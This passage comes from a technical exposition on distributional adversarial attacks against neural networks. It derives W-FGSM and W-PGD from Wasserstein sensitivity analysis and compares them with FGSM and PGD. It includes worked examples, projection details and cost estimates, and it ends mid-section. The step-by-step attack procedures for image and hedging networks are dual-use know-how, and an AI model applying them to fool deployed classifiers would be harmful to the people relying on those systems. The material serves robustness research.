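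The slope at $p = 1$ therefore depends on the shape of the loss everywhere. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves that the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $\delta$ times the Lipschitz constant, and by exactly this amount if the loss grows at that rate far from the data. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the extra term is $\delta$ times the dual norm of the weights, as *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) had already shown. This term contains no gradient at a data point, so an attacker cannot use it to choose which images to alter or in which direction.

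### What a limit theorem establishes

The theorem means that for every tolerance $\tau > 0$ there is a radius below which the error of the linear approximation is less than $\tau\delta$. It does not give that radius, which may be different for every network and data set.

Consider a loss that is flat at the data and has a kink a small distance $c$ away: $J(x) = \max(x - c, 0)$, with all data at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so $\Upsilon = 0$ for every positive $c$, and this is the correct slope. But the exact worst-case loss at $p = 2$ is

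$$V(\delta) = \frac{\delta^2}{4c} \quad \text{for } \delta \le 2c, \qquad V(\delta) = \delta - c \quad \text{for } \delta \ge 2c.$$

In the first range, the attacker moves a fraction $(\delta/2c)^2$ of the mass to the point $2c$ and leaves the rest where it is. At $\delta = 2c$ the loss has grown by $\delta/2$, but the linear approximation predicts no growth. The approximation is useful only for radii well below $c$, and $c$ cannot be determined from the gradient at 0. A ReLU network has many kinks, and an image may be close to several of them.

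Stronger assumptions give explicit error bounds. Gao shows that the error is at most $\hbar\delta^2$ when $p = 2$ and the gradient changes by at most $\hbar$ times the distance moved. In the example above, the gradient jumps, so no such $\hbar$ exists and the factor $1/(4c)$ can be arbitrarily large. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) extends the upper bound to higher derivatives. It shows that the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus $p - 1$ penalties on successive derivatives and a final penalty on how fast the highest of them can change. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) gives an exact second-order term, but only for data distributions in which no single point has positive probability,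 which excludes every finite test set.

Bartl and colleagues show that, under a slightly stricter growth condition, the slope of $V$ at a radius $R > 0$ is the same power mean of gradient norms, taken over the worst distribution at radius $R$ instead of over the original data. If several distributions are equally bad, the slope is the largest of their power means. So $V$ departs from its tangent at zero to the extent that gradient norms at the attacked inputs differ from those at the clean ones.

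At larger radii, the approximation $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$ may be too low or too high. It is too low in the regression example. For a loss that levels off, as any bounded loss must, it eventually becomes too high. The perturbation still satisfies the budget exactly at every radius, because the identity $p(q-1) = q$ does not depend on $\delta$. If some pixels leave the permitted range, clipping them back only shortens the moves in any $l_r$ norm. The altered inputs therefore always form a legitimate attack, and the loss measured on them is a lower bound on $V(\delta)$ even where the linear approximation is inaccurate.

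## The one-step attack and the Fast Gradient Sign Method

The perturbation that attains the slope $\Upsilon$ is an explicit function of the gradients, so an attacker can apply it to a real data set. Bai and colleagues did this and kept the name FGSM for the result, because the original method is a special case of it. W-FGSM, with a W for Wasserstein, is a clearer name for the general version. Given a trained network, $n$ labelled images and a budget $\delta$, it has three steps:

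1. For each image, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with one backward pass through the network, and then its dual norm $\|g_i\|_s$.
2. Combine the norms over the whole data set into $\Upsilon = \big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_s^q\big)^{1/q}$.
3. Move each image to $x_i' = x_i + \delta\, h(g_i)\,(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, and clip any pixel value that leaves the permitted range.

W-FGSM requires the attacker to compute the gradients for all the images before perturbing any of them, whereas ordinary FGSM can process one image at a time. This is because the step length for each image depends on the size of its gradient relative to $\Upsilon$, which depends on all the gradients. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the gradients amount to about 31 million numbers, which fit easily in memory. For a much larger data set, the attacker can store only the gradient norms and compute each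 gradient again in the third step, which doubles the number of gradient computations.

More importantly, how far an image moves depends on which other images are in the data set. For example, suppose $p = 2$ and the attacker doubles the data set by adding images around which the loss is flat. Their gradients are zero, so $\Upsilon$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and every original image moves $\sqrt 2$ times as far. The added images do not move, so their share of the budget goes to the original ones.

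An attacker who computes a separate $\Upsilon$ for each batch of images stays within the Wasserstein ball but cannot shift budget between batches, so the first-order gain is smaller unless all batches have the same $\Upsilon$. With one image per batch, this becomes the pointwise attack, because $\Upsilon$ is $\|g_i\|_s$, the ratio in the third step is 1, and every image moves by exactly $\delta$.

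### Direction and step length

The input norm fixes the direction $h(g)$, and $p$ fixes how strongly the step length depends on the size of the gradient. Bartl and colleagues give the direction for a general $l_r$ norm. Its component for pixel $j$ is

$$h(g)_j = \mathrm{sign}(g_j)\left(\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|_s}\right)^{s-1}.$$

This has the same form as the rule for step lengths, with pixels in place of images and $s$ in place of $q$. Bai and colleagues therefore call $p$ the index of "image-wise flexibility" and $r$ the index of "pixel-wise flexibility". If $r = \infty$, then $s - 1 = 0$ and all pixels of an image change by the same amount. If $p = \infty$, then $q - 1 = 0$ and all images move by the same distance. If either index is 2, the corresponding exponent is 1 and the change is proportional to the gradient.

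Bai and colleagues run their experiments with $p$ and $r$ each equal to 2 or $\infty$, which gives four attacks:

| $p$ | $r$ | Altered image | Slope $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | $x + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | mean of $\lVert g\rVert_1$ |
| ∞ | 2 | $x + \delta\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | mean of $\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| 2 | ∞ | $x + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\lVert g\rVert_1/\Upsilon$ | root mean square of $\lVert g\rVert_1$ |
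| 2 | 2 | $x + \delta\, g/\Upsilon$ | root mean square of $\lVert g\rVert_2$ |

When $p = r = \infty$, the factor $(\|g\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ equals 1 for every gradient, so the attack does not depend on $\Upsilon$, and the steepest direction is the sign vector of the gradient. This is exactly the FGSM that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014.

At $p = r = 2$ the direction is $g/\|g\|_2$ and the step length is $\delta\|g\|_2/\Upsilon$. The two factors $\|g\|_2$ cancel, and what remains is the plain gradient times $\delta/\Upsilon$, the same constant for every image. A similar cancellation happens whenever $p = r$. The budget constraint then reads

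$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |v_{ij}|^p \le \delta^p,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the change to pixel $j$ of image $i$. It treats the data set as one long list of pixels, and it makes no difference where one image ends and the next begins.

The boundaries between images do matter in the two mixed cases. With $p = \infty$ and $r = 2$, every image has the same allowance $\delta$, which is divided among its pixels so that those with larger gradients change more. With $p = 2$ and $r = \infty$, the allowance is divided among the images instead. Within one image, every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, as in FGSM. This amount is larger for images with steeper losses, so the FGSM pattern may be strong in one image and almost invisible in another.

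Two of these attacks have precursors. The step $\delta g/\|g\|_2$ is the Fast Gradient $L_2$ method, a name that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits to Kurakin and co-authors. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a Fast Gradient Value method, which adds the raw gradient to the image and puts no limit on the change to any pixel. This is W-FGSM with $p = r = 2$ and a budget of $\delta = \Upsilon$. Under a budget on the root mean square of the moves, the raw gradient is the best choice to first order, even though, unlike the normalized gradient, it changes some images much more than others.

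A gradient step can satisfy a budget without being optimal for it. Kurakin and co-authors also proposed a Fast Gradient $L_\infty$ method, which divides the gradient by its largest component. Scaled by $\delta$, this step keeps every pixel within $\delta$ of its original value, as FGSM does, but only the most sensitive pixel changes by the full $\delta$. For the gradient $(3, -1)$, the step is $(1, -1/3)\,\delta$ and raises the linearized loss by $3.33\delta$, while the sign vector raises it by $4\delta$ under the same limit.

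Budgets for different input norms cannot be compared directly. An FGSM step changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\delta$, so it moves the image an $l_2$ distance of about $55\delta$. Bai and colleagues use $\delta = 8/255$ as one of their $l_\infty$ budgets, which gives an $l_2$ distance of 1.74, more than three times the $l_2$ budget of 1/2 that they use alongside it.

### A worked example with two inputs

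Suppose two inputs of two pixels each have gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the input norm is $l_\infty$. The dual norm is $l_1$, so the gradients have sizes 4 and 1. The steepest directions are the sign vectors $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$.

For $p = 2$ the sensitivity is

$$\Upsilon = \sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 1^2}{2}} = \sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.92.$$

The attack moves the first input by $4\delta/2.92 \approx 1.37\delta$, adding $(1.37, -1.37)\,\delta$, and the second by $\delta/2.92 \approx 0.34\delta$, adding $(0.34, 0.34)\,\delta$. The mean of the squared moves is $(1.88 + 0.12)\,\delta^2/2 = \delta^2$, so the attack uses exactly its budget. The linearized loss rises by $4 \cdot 1.37\delta$ on the first input and by $1 \cdot 0.34\delta$ on the second. The average is $2.92\delta$, which matches the formula.

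For $p = \infty$ the budget limits only the largest move, so both inputs move by $\delta$ and the average gain is $(4 + 1)\delta/2 = 2.5\delta$. The moves change gradually between these cases. At $p = 10$ they are $1.05\delta$ and $0.90\delta$, and the average gain is $2.55\delta$.

With the $l_2$ norm as the input norm, the sizes of the gradients are 3.16 and 0.71. The changes in all four cases, in units of $\delta$, are:

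| $p$ | $r$ | Change to the first input | Change to the second input | $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2.50 |
| ∞ | 2 | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.93 |
| 2 | ∞ | (1.37, −1.37) | (0.34, 0.34) | 2.92 |
| 2 | 2 | (1.31, −0.44) | (0.22, 0.22) | 2.29 |

Under the $l_\infty$ norm, the attack with $p = 2$ gains 17% more than FGSM. How large this advantage is depends only on how unequal the gradients are. The square of a root mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the ratio of the two slopes is

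$$\frac{\Upsilon_{p=2}}{\Upsilon_{p=\infty}} = \sqrt{1 + c^2},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the dual norms divided by their mean. Here the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, which gives $\sqrt{1.36} \approx 1.17$. If all gradients have the same size, the advantage disappears. If the loss is equally steep on a tenth of the images and flat on the rest, the ratio is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, and W-FGSM moves the vulnerable tenth 3.2 times as far as FGSM does.

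The choice of $p$ can matter just as much to someone who uses the Wasserstein ball to make a decision. In *Scenario-based Regularization*, Fonseca and Junca (2025) constructed a problem with one decision variable in which the robust solutions for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ have about the same average cost on new data, but the solution for $p = 2$ has clearly larger extreme losses. They attribute such differences to the way $p$ combines the gradient norms of the individual data points. This constructed example doesn't show which value of $p$ is safer in general.

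W-FGSM with finite $p$ uses the sizes of the gradients, so it can produce different altered images when the loss is replaced by an increasing function of itself. The replacement multiplies each image's gradient by a positive number, which can greatly change the relative sizes but preserves the signs, so FGSM produces the same images as before. For example, suppose a linear classifier has the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correctly classified image and negative for a misclassified one. At $p = 2$, W-FGSM moves an image with margin −3 $e^3 \approx 20$ times as far as an image with margin 3, although the classifier already gets the first image wrong. If the loss is instead 1 minus the probability of the true label, the two images move equally far.

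### The endpoint p = ∞

The theorem of Bartl and colleagues does not cover FGSM, because it assumes a finite $p$ and a strictly convex norm, and FGSM meets neither assumption. Letting $p$ go to infinity in the formula leads to FGSM, but this does not prove the result for $p = \infty$, because the theorem holds for each $p$ only when $\delta$ is small enough, and how small may depend on $p$. The proof for Lipschitz losses with a gradient at almost every data point does include $p = \infty$. There is also a much shorter argument for $p = \infty$ that does not need Hölder's inequality.

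In the $W_\infty$ problem, the worst-case loss equals the average, over the $n$ inputs, of the largest loss within $\delta$ of each input. The attacker can therefore solve the problem pointwise, as $n$ separate maximizations, one per input.

What remains is the problem for a single input $x$ with gradient $g$. That the loss has a gradient at $x$ means that

$$J(x + v, y) = J(x, y) + \langle g, v\rangle + \rho(v), \qquad |\rho(v)| \le \varepsilon(\delta)\,\delta \quad \text{whenever } \|v\|_r \le \delta,$$

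with $\varepsilon(\delta)$ going to zero as $\delta$ does. By the definition of the dual norm, $\langle g, v\rangle$ is at most $\delta\|g\|_s$, and the move $v = \delta h(g)$ attains this value. Hence

$$\delta\|g\|_s - \varepsilon(\delta)\,\delta \;\le\; \max_{\|v\|_r \le \delta} J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \;\le\; \delta\|g\|_s + \varepsilon(\delta)\,\delta.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ and averaging over the $n$ inputs gives the slope $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_s$, which is $\Upsilon$ for $q = 1$. The lower bound uses only the perturbation $\delta h(g)$, so the one-step attack falls short of the worst case by at most $2\varepsilon(\delta)\,\delta$ on each input. For $r = \infty$ this attack is FGSM. If the data come from a continuous distribution instead of a finite list, the averaging step needs another assumption, such as a Lipschitz loss, to keep the quotients bounded so that the limit can pass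 inside the expectation.

The argument requires a gradient at each data point, but the gradient need not be continuous. It works for every norm, whether or not the steepest direction is unique. Bai and colleagues call $h$ "uniquely determined" by the equation $\langle h(g), g\rangle = \|g\|_s$. This is true for $r = 2$ if $h(g)$ is also required to have length 1. For $r = \infty$, $h(g)$ is not unique when a coordinate of the gradient is zero. For example, if $g = (3, 0)$, every vector $(1, t)$ with $t$ between −1 and 1 has length 1 and inner product 3 with $g$.

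Software sets the sign of zero to zero, so FGSM doesn't change a pixel where the gradient is zero. This doesn't affect the first-order increase in the loss, but it can make the actual increase smaller. For example, the loss $J = 3x_1 + x_2^2$ has gradient $(3, 0)$ at the origin. FGSM raises the loss by $3\delta$, but moving the second pixel by $\delta$ as well would raise it by $3\delta + \delta^2$.

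A pixel is blocked by the permitted range if it is already at 1 and the loss rises with its brightness, or already at 0 and the loss rises as it gets darker. Under an $l_\infty$ budget, each pixel has its own allowance of $\delta$, so a blocked pixel does not affect how far the others can move. The true slope is therefore the average $l_1$ norm of the gradients over the unblocked pixels, and FGSM followed by clipping attains it.

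The attacks that share a budget do not have this property. Suppose the gradient is $(3, -1)$, the first pixel is already at 1, and the budget is pointwise in the $l_2$ norm. The normalized gradient gives the step $(0.95, -0.32)\,\delta$, which clipping reduces to $(0, -0.32)\,\delta$, with a gain of $0.32\delta$. Setting the blocked component to zero before normalizing gives the step $(0, -1)\,\delta$ and a gain of $\delta$. For $p = 2$ the attacker should also make this correction before computing $\Upsilon$, or some of the budget will go to images where clipping removes it. The effect may be large on the MNIST handwritten digits, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary, because almost every pixel is close to one end of its range.

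### What the derivation adds to FGSM

Bai and colleagues write that recovering FGSM as a special case lends it "a further theoretical underpinning", but the central fact was known from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by linearizing the loss around the input and finding the best perturbation under a limit on the largest pixel change. This is the single-input step of the argument above, without the error term.

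For logistic regression they went further and observed that FGSM is exact. The loss there depends on the input only through $w \cdot x$, and it always falls as the margin grows, so the best perturbation is the one that reduces the margin most. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and bias $b$, the worst-case loss at every radius is

$$V(\delta) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + \exp(\delta\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b))\big)\Big],$$

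provided pixel values may leave their range. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, this attack with $\delta = 0.25$ raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For linear classifiers of this kind, the original derivation is thus stronger than the sensitivity result, which holds only as $\delta$ goes to zero.

At $p = \infty$, the Wasserstein formulation compares FGSM with a wider class of attacks. FGSM is optimal to first order among all distributions in the $W_\infty$ ball, including those produced by choosing perturbations at random or by replacing one image with several altered versions. The $W_\infty$ worst case equals the pointwise worst case, so none of these attacks does better than moving each input to its worst point, and extending the result from single inputs to distributions takes only a line or two. The new derivation is correct, but it therefore adds only modest support for FGSM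 in its original setting.

The theory adds more when $p$ is finite. The images that FGSM produces also lie in the $W_p$ ball of radius $\delta$ for every $p$, but their first-order gain is the mean of the dual norms, whereas the best attack gains the $q$-th power mean. The two are equal only if all the gradients have the same dual norm. So FGSM is generally not optimal for a distributional attacker, and the theory shows how large the shortfall is and how to divide the budget among the images to remove it. This division depends on the gradients of all the images together, so linearizing the loss one image at a time could not have produced it. Bai and colleagues believe that nobody had carried out attacks under a distributional threat model before. They say that even papers that used such models to motivate a training method tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

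Despite both derivations, FGSM is not a strong attack at the budgets people use. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was designed to be fast, not optimal. On ImageNet, Kurakin and co-authors measured error rates under FGSM between about 63% and 69% for all budgets from 2 to 32 on the 255-step pixel scale, as reported in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The linear approximation predicts sixteen times as much added loss at a budget of 32 as at 2. The error rate need not grow in proportion to the loss, but it had room to rise, since about a third of the images were still classified correctly. A single step along the gradient at the original image evidently made little use of the larger budgets.

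## The multi-step attack and Projected Gradient Descent

A single step relies on the gradients at the clean images, which say little about the loss once the images have moved far. W-PGD, the multi-step attack of Bai and colleagues, divides the movement into short steps and computes new gradients before each one. Given $n$ labelled images $x_i$ and a budget $\delta$, it starts with the copies $x_i' = x_i$ and repeats three operations $I$ times:

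1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at each copy $x_i'$, and combine the dual norms into $\Upsilon$ as in W-FGSM.
2. Move each copy by $\alpha\, h(g_i)\,(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. If the copies have left the Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around the clean data, bring them back. Clip pixel values that leave the permitted range.

The second operation applies W-FGSM to the current images, with $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$. Bai and colleagues set $\alpha = \rho\delta/I$, so $\rho$ is the ratio of the total step length to the budget. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) use the same algorithm to attack neural networks that hedge options. These networks take simulated price paths as inputs instead of images.

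If the loss is linear and no pixel reaches the end of its range, the gradient is the same at every step, and $I$ steps of length $\delta/I$ add up to exactly one W-FGSM step. Iteration can therefore help only when the gradient changes between steps.

### How new gradients redirect the budget

Take two inputs of one pixel each, with $p = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. Moving the first input by $m$ raises its loss by $4m - 2m^2$, which starts out steep, peaks at $m = 1$ and then falls. The loss on the second input rises by 1 per unit throughout. The gradients at the clean inputs are 4 and 1, so W-FGSM spends most of the budget on the first input and overshoots the peak:

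| Attack | First move | Second move | Average added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| W-FGSM | 1.37 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| W-PGD, 20 steps of $\delta/20$ | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| W-PGD, until it stops changing | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.54 |

The linear approximation predicts that W-FGSM will increase the loss by 2.92, but the actual increase is about a third of that. W-FGSM also increases the loss less than ordinary FGSM, whose result lies in the $W_2$ ball too. W-PGD begins like W-FGSM, but by the tenth step the gradient at the first input has fallen from 4 to 1.6, and from the thirteenth step on, the second input moves further at each step than the first input does. The last row is the exact worst case for this example. The loss is concave in the moves, so splitting an input's mass between several points does not increase it.

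The 20-step attack uses only 92% of its budget. Each step has length $\alpha$, measured as a $p$-th power mean over the data set. By the triangle inequality, 20 steps of length $\delta/20$ reach a distance of $\delta$ only if they all point in the same direction and divide the budget among the data points in the same way. An attack that changes direction therefore cannot reach the edge of the ball when $\rho = 1$. A larger $\rho$ makes this possible but requires more or longer steps.

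A larger $\rho$ also helps when some pixels are already at the limit of their range. For the earlier image with gradient $(3, -1)$ and a first pixel that cannot get brighter, one normalized $l_2$ step followed by clipping moves the second pixel by only $0.32\delta$. Twenty steps of $\delta/20$ move it the same distance if the gradient stays the same, because clipping discards the same share of every step. The attack needs a total step length of about $3.2\delta$ to move the second pixel by nearly the full $\delta$.

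### What the theorem guarantees about the steps

The first-order theorem holds for any data distribution, including one that an attacker has already altered. Each W-PGD step is therefore the best small step from the current data, up to an error that vanishes faster than $\alpha$. But the theorem does not guarantee that repeated steps reach the worst distribution within $\delta$ of the clean data, because a step that is best locally may lead away from a much higher loss elsewhere within that distance.

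One can say something about where the attack comes to rest. Suppose that it has reached the edge of the ball, that the third operation shrinks all moves by a common factor, and that no pixel is at the end of its range. Write $Z$ for the moves so far and $\alpha T$ for the next step. Shrinking $Z + \alpha T$ by a factor $c$ gives back $Z$ only if $Z$ is a positive multiple of $T$. Since $T$ has power mean 1 and $Z$ has power mean $\delta$, this means that

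$$Z = \delta\, T, \qquad \text{with } T \text{ computed from the gradients at } X + Z.$$

So the attack stops on the edge only where its moves divide the whole budget in the best way for the gradients at the attacked inputs. No small change within the budget then raises the loss to first order. This condition is necessary for a global maximum, but a local maximum or a saddle point also satisfies it. The attack can also fail to start. An image on a flat part of the loss never moves, even if a steep part is nearby, and if every gradient is zero, the formula divides by zero.

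The experiments of He and colleagues show that W-PGD does miss the maximum in practice. They attacked a hedging strategy trained on simulated stock prices whose variance is itself random. For comparison they built a variant, WBPGD, which writes the move of each price path as a length times a direction and updates the two separately. One version of each attack may alter only the prices, and another may alter the variances too. Without any attack the hedging loss is 1.928. Under attack it is:

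| $\delta$ | W-PGD, prices | WBPGD, prices | W-PGD, prices and variances | WBPGD, prices and variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.964 | 1.964 | 1.965 | 1.966 |
| 0.1 | 2.437 | 2.447 | 2.439 | 2.466 |
| 0.5 | 7.541 | 8.075 | 7.468 | 7.739 |

At $\delta = 0.01$ the two methods find nearly the same loss, as expected where the linear approximation is good. At $\delta = 0.5$, WBPGD adds 9.5% more loss than W-PGD when only prices may change, so W-PGD has not found the worst case. An attacker who may also change variances can leave them as they are, so the true worst case for prices and variances is at least as high as for prices alone. But at $\delta = 0.5$ both methods found lower losses when variances could change too, so neither found the worst case for prices and variances.

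Any loss that W-PGD reaches is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the accuracy under the attack is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. These bounds hold only if the attacked data lie in the Wasserstein ball, which the third operation ensures.

### Returning to the Wasserstein ball

The attacked data have left the ball if their Wasserstein distance from the clean data exceeds $\delta$. For $n$ clean and $n$ attacked images of equal weight, computing this distance means pairing each clean image with a different attacked image so that the $p$-th power mean of the distances within pairs is as small as possible. The full algorithm of Bai and colleagues finds this matching with an optimal transport solver, then moves each attacked image in a straight line towards its clean partner until the power mean is $\delta$.

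Changing a label has infinite cost, so the solver only needs to match images within the same class. That still leaves a great deal of work. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, which makes ten million pairs of a clean and an attacked image, and the distances change after every step. Bai and colleagues found the solver too expensive and in their experiments always paired each image with its own attacked copy. With $v_i = x_i' - x_i$ for the move of image $i$, the distance to check becomes

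$$D = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|v_i\|_r^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the projection replaces every $v_i$ by $c\,v_i$ with the common factor $c = \min(1, \delta/D)$.

The result always lies in the ball. The Wasserstein distance is a minimum over transport plans, and pairing each image with its perturbed copy is one such plan, so the distance is at most $D$. Multiplying all moves by $c$ multiplies $D$ by $c$, which brings it down to at most $\delta$. Clipping pixel values afterwards can only shorten the moves.

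The shortcut never lets an attack exceed the budget, but it can shrink an attack more than necessary. Suppose two images with the same label are at 0 and 10 on a line, and the attack moves the first to 6 and the second to 4. With each image paired with its own copy, $D$ is 6. Matching 0 with 4 and 10 with 6 gives a Wasserstein distance of only 4. With a budget of 5, the shortcut would shrink this attack even though it is already within the budget.

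For small budgets, another matching is hardly ever cheaper than pairing each attacked image with its original. If no image moves by more than half the smallest distance between two clean images of the same class, the nearest clean image in its class to each attacked image is its own original, so no other matching is cheaper. Under a pointwise $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, two photographs of the same class would have to agree to within 16/255 at every pixel for another matching to be cheaper. For finite $p$, an attacker can move a few images much further, so the condition is harder to guarantee.

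The shortcut also excludes attacks that split one image into several versions. He and colleagues prove that restricting the attacker to one altered copy per input changes the worst-case loss by an amount that vanishes faster than $\delta$. The attack that achieves the slope $\Upsilon$ already has this form.

Neither paper prints the common factor correctly. The 2023 appendix of Bai and colleagues has $\delta/D$ with no cap at 1, which stretches any attack inside the ball until it reaches the edge. After a first step of $\delta/20$, for example, the factor is 20, and the attack immediately becomes W-FGSM. The attacked data stay in the ball, but the method can no longer stop at a peak inside it. For a single input with added loss $4m - 2m^2$ and a budget of 1.5, the attack would jump to $m = 1.5$, where the added loss is 1.5. Every later step would turn back towards the peak at $m = 1$, where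 it is 2, but the stretching would undo the step. The paper by He and colleagues has $\max(1, \delta/D)$, which stretches attacks inside the ball and leaves those outside it unchanged. Read literally, this would let the attack exceed its budget without limit. Since the text in both papers describes a projection, these are most likely misprints for $\min(1, \delta/D)$.

### When W-PGD is exactly PGD

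Bai and colleagues write that for $p = r = \infty$ their update "gives exactly" FGSM and PGD. A single step of size $\delta$ from the clean images is indeed the FGSM step, but whether the multi-step update matches PGD depends on the projection.

At $p = r = \infty$, the multi-step attack and PGD take the same step, adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. PGD then clips each pixel separately, while the multi-step attack shrinks every change to every image by a common factor if $D$ exceeds $\delta$. Here $D$ is the largest change to any pixel of any image.

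Suppose the step size is $0.4\delta$, and the latest step has brought two images of two pixels each to the changes in the first row below, in units of $\delta$:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Before the projection | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Clipping each pixel | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| One common factor | (1, 0.43) | (0.43, 0.14) |

Clipping reduces only the one change that exceeded the budget. Multiplying all four changes by 1/1.4 also shrinks the three that were within the budget, including those to the second image.

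The main text of the 2023 paper requires only a projection that keeps the attacked data inside the ball. Clipping is such a projection when $p = r = \infty$, and with it the attack reduces exactly to PGD if both methods use the same step size and starting point. (Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from random points in the allowed set, whereas the 2023 appendix starts from the clean images.) With the common factor from the appendix, the reduction holds only until the change in some pixel exceeds $\delta$. If the attack starts from the clean images and the total length of its steps is at most $\delta$, no pixel can change by more than $\delta$, so the factor has no effect and the two methods coincide. The final conference version of the paper keeps the same factor as the first version of June 2023.

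Clipping is the natural choice here because it moves the attacked data to the nearest permitted point in the ordinary Euclidean sense. The best projection for the other attacks follows from the shape of the permitted set:

- For $p = \infty$ and $r = 2$, each image has its own $l_2$ ball. PGD for this budget shrinks each image by its own factor $\min(1, \delta/\|v_i\|_2)$, and W-PGD agrees with it exactly if it does the same.
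- For $p = r = 2$, the permitted moves of all images together form one large Euclidean ball, and the common factor leads to its nearest point. W-PGD is then ordinary projected gradient ascent on the average loss, with $\Upsilon$ setting the length of the step.
- For $p = 2$ and $r = \infty$, the common factor gives a permitted attack but generally not the nearest one.

How much the wrong projection weakens a pointwise attack depends on the number of steps. If one pixel is held at $\delta$ and another pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, each step with the common factor multiplies the second pixel's distance from $\delta$ by $\delta/(\delta + \alpha)$. In the table above, the pixel at $0.43\delta$ would move to $0.59\delta$ and then $0.71\delta$, while clipping would take it from $0.6\delta$ to $\delta$ in one step. With $\alpha = \delta/20$, halving the distance takes about 14 steps. Both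 methods approach the same result if the signs of the gradients settle, but an attack with few steps may end well short of it.

Bai and colleagues use 50-step PGD to measure pointwise accuracy at their smaller budgets. Applying the common factor to this attack would make it too weak and exaggerate the additional damage from the distributional attack.

The common factor has an advantage at finite $p$, where images share a budget. Suppose the loss becomes flat once an image is misclassified, as with a loss that Bai and colleagues designed for these attacks. Misclassified images then stop moving outwards, while the others continue. Each shrinking by the common factor moves the misclassified images back towards their originals, which frees budget that was not needed to keep them misclassified. If one of them becomes correctly classified again, its gradient returns and the next step pushes it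 back out.

### The cost of global quantities

PGD attacks each image independently, so one can run all 50 steps on 100 images before loading the next 100, or split the images across machines that never communicate. W-PGD does not allow this, because each step requires $\Upsilon$ and each projection requires $D$, and both depend on all the images. The attack must therefore process the whole data set before it can update any image again.

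The arithmetic need not increase much. When each image is paired with its own copy, $\Upsilon$ and $D$ are averages of numbers that are easy to compute, and each step requires one gradient per image, as in PGD. But the attacker needs more storage, because the altered copies of all images must be kept between steps, in addition to the gradients, which W-FGSM already had to store or compute twice. For the 5,000 ImageNet images that Bai and colleagues attack, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, one full set of copies or gradients contains about 750 million numbers, or 3 gigabytes in single precision. This is manageable for a test set but much less so for a training set of a million images.

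The number of steps adds more to the running time than the averages do. Bai and colleagues report that a five-step attack takes five times as long as their one-step attack, and a 50-step attack takes ten times as long as the five-step one. Their 50-step runs took between 1 and 12 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the network. Image size matters less because it affects only the first layer of the network, and because the explicit formula avoids any search over distributions in thousands of dimensions.

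A common way of strengthening PGD can also break a shared budget. Because PGD can stop at a poor local maximum, experimenters often run it several times from random starting points and keep the most damaging run for each image. The combination stays within the limit when each image has its own, but it may exceed a shared budget. Suppose the budget is 5 at $p = 2$, and there are two images, a cat and a dog. One run moves the cat by 7 and the dog by 1, and another moves the cat by 1 and the dog by 7. Each run has $D = 5$, but if the larger move does more damage to each image, the combination moves both by 7 and has $D = 7$. The attacker can either keep the best complete run or shrink the combination to fit the budget and measure its effect again.

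The network's parameters change after every training batch, so a value of $\Upsilon$ computed over the whole training set is out of date almost immediately. In their 2023 appendix, Bai and colleagues propose computing $\Upsilon$ once per pass through the training data, using the parameters from the end of the previous pass, and using that value for every batch in the pass. Giving each batch its own budget avoids the outdated value.

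## Duality, regularization and gradient flows as other derivations

The attacker's budget in $V(\delta)$ limits an average over all images. A common way to handle such a limit is to replace it with a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of $\|x' - x\|_r^p$, which gives the dual form of the problem. The attacker then decides how far to move each image by weighing the increase in loss against the penalty. According to Bai and colleagues, most earlier work on Wasserstein robustness used the dual form instead of sensitivity analysis. For small budgets, the two give the same perturbations. Bounding the worst-case loss by a gradient penalty leads to the same $\Upsilon$, and following the loss uphill in ever smaller steps leads to the same directions.

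### A price on movement

Gao and colleagues state the dual for a finite data set, finite $p$ and a loss that grows no faster than the $p$-th power of the distance:

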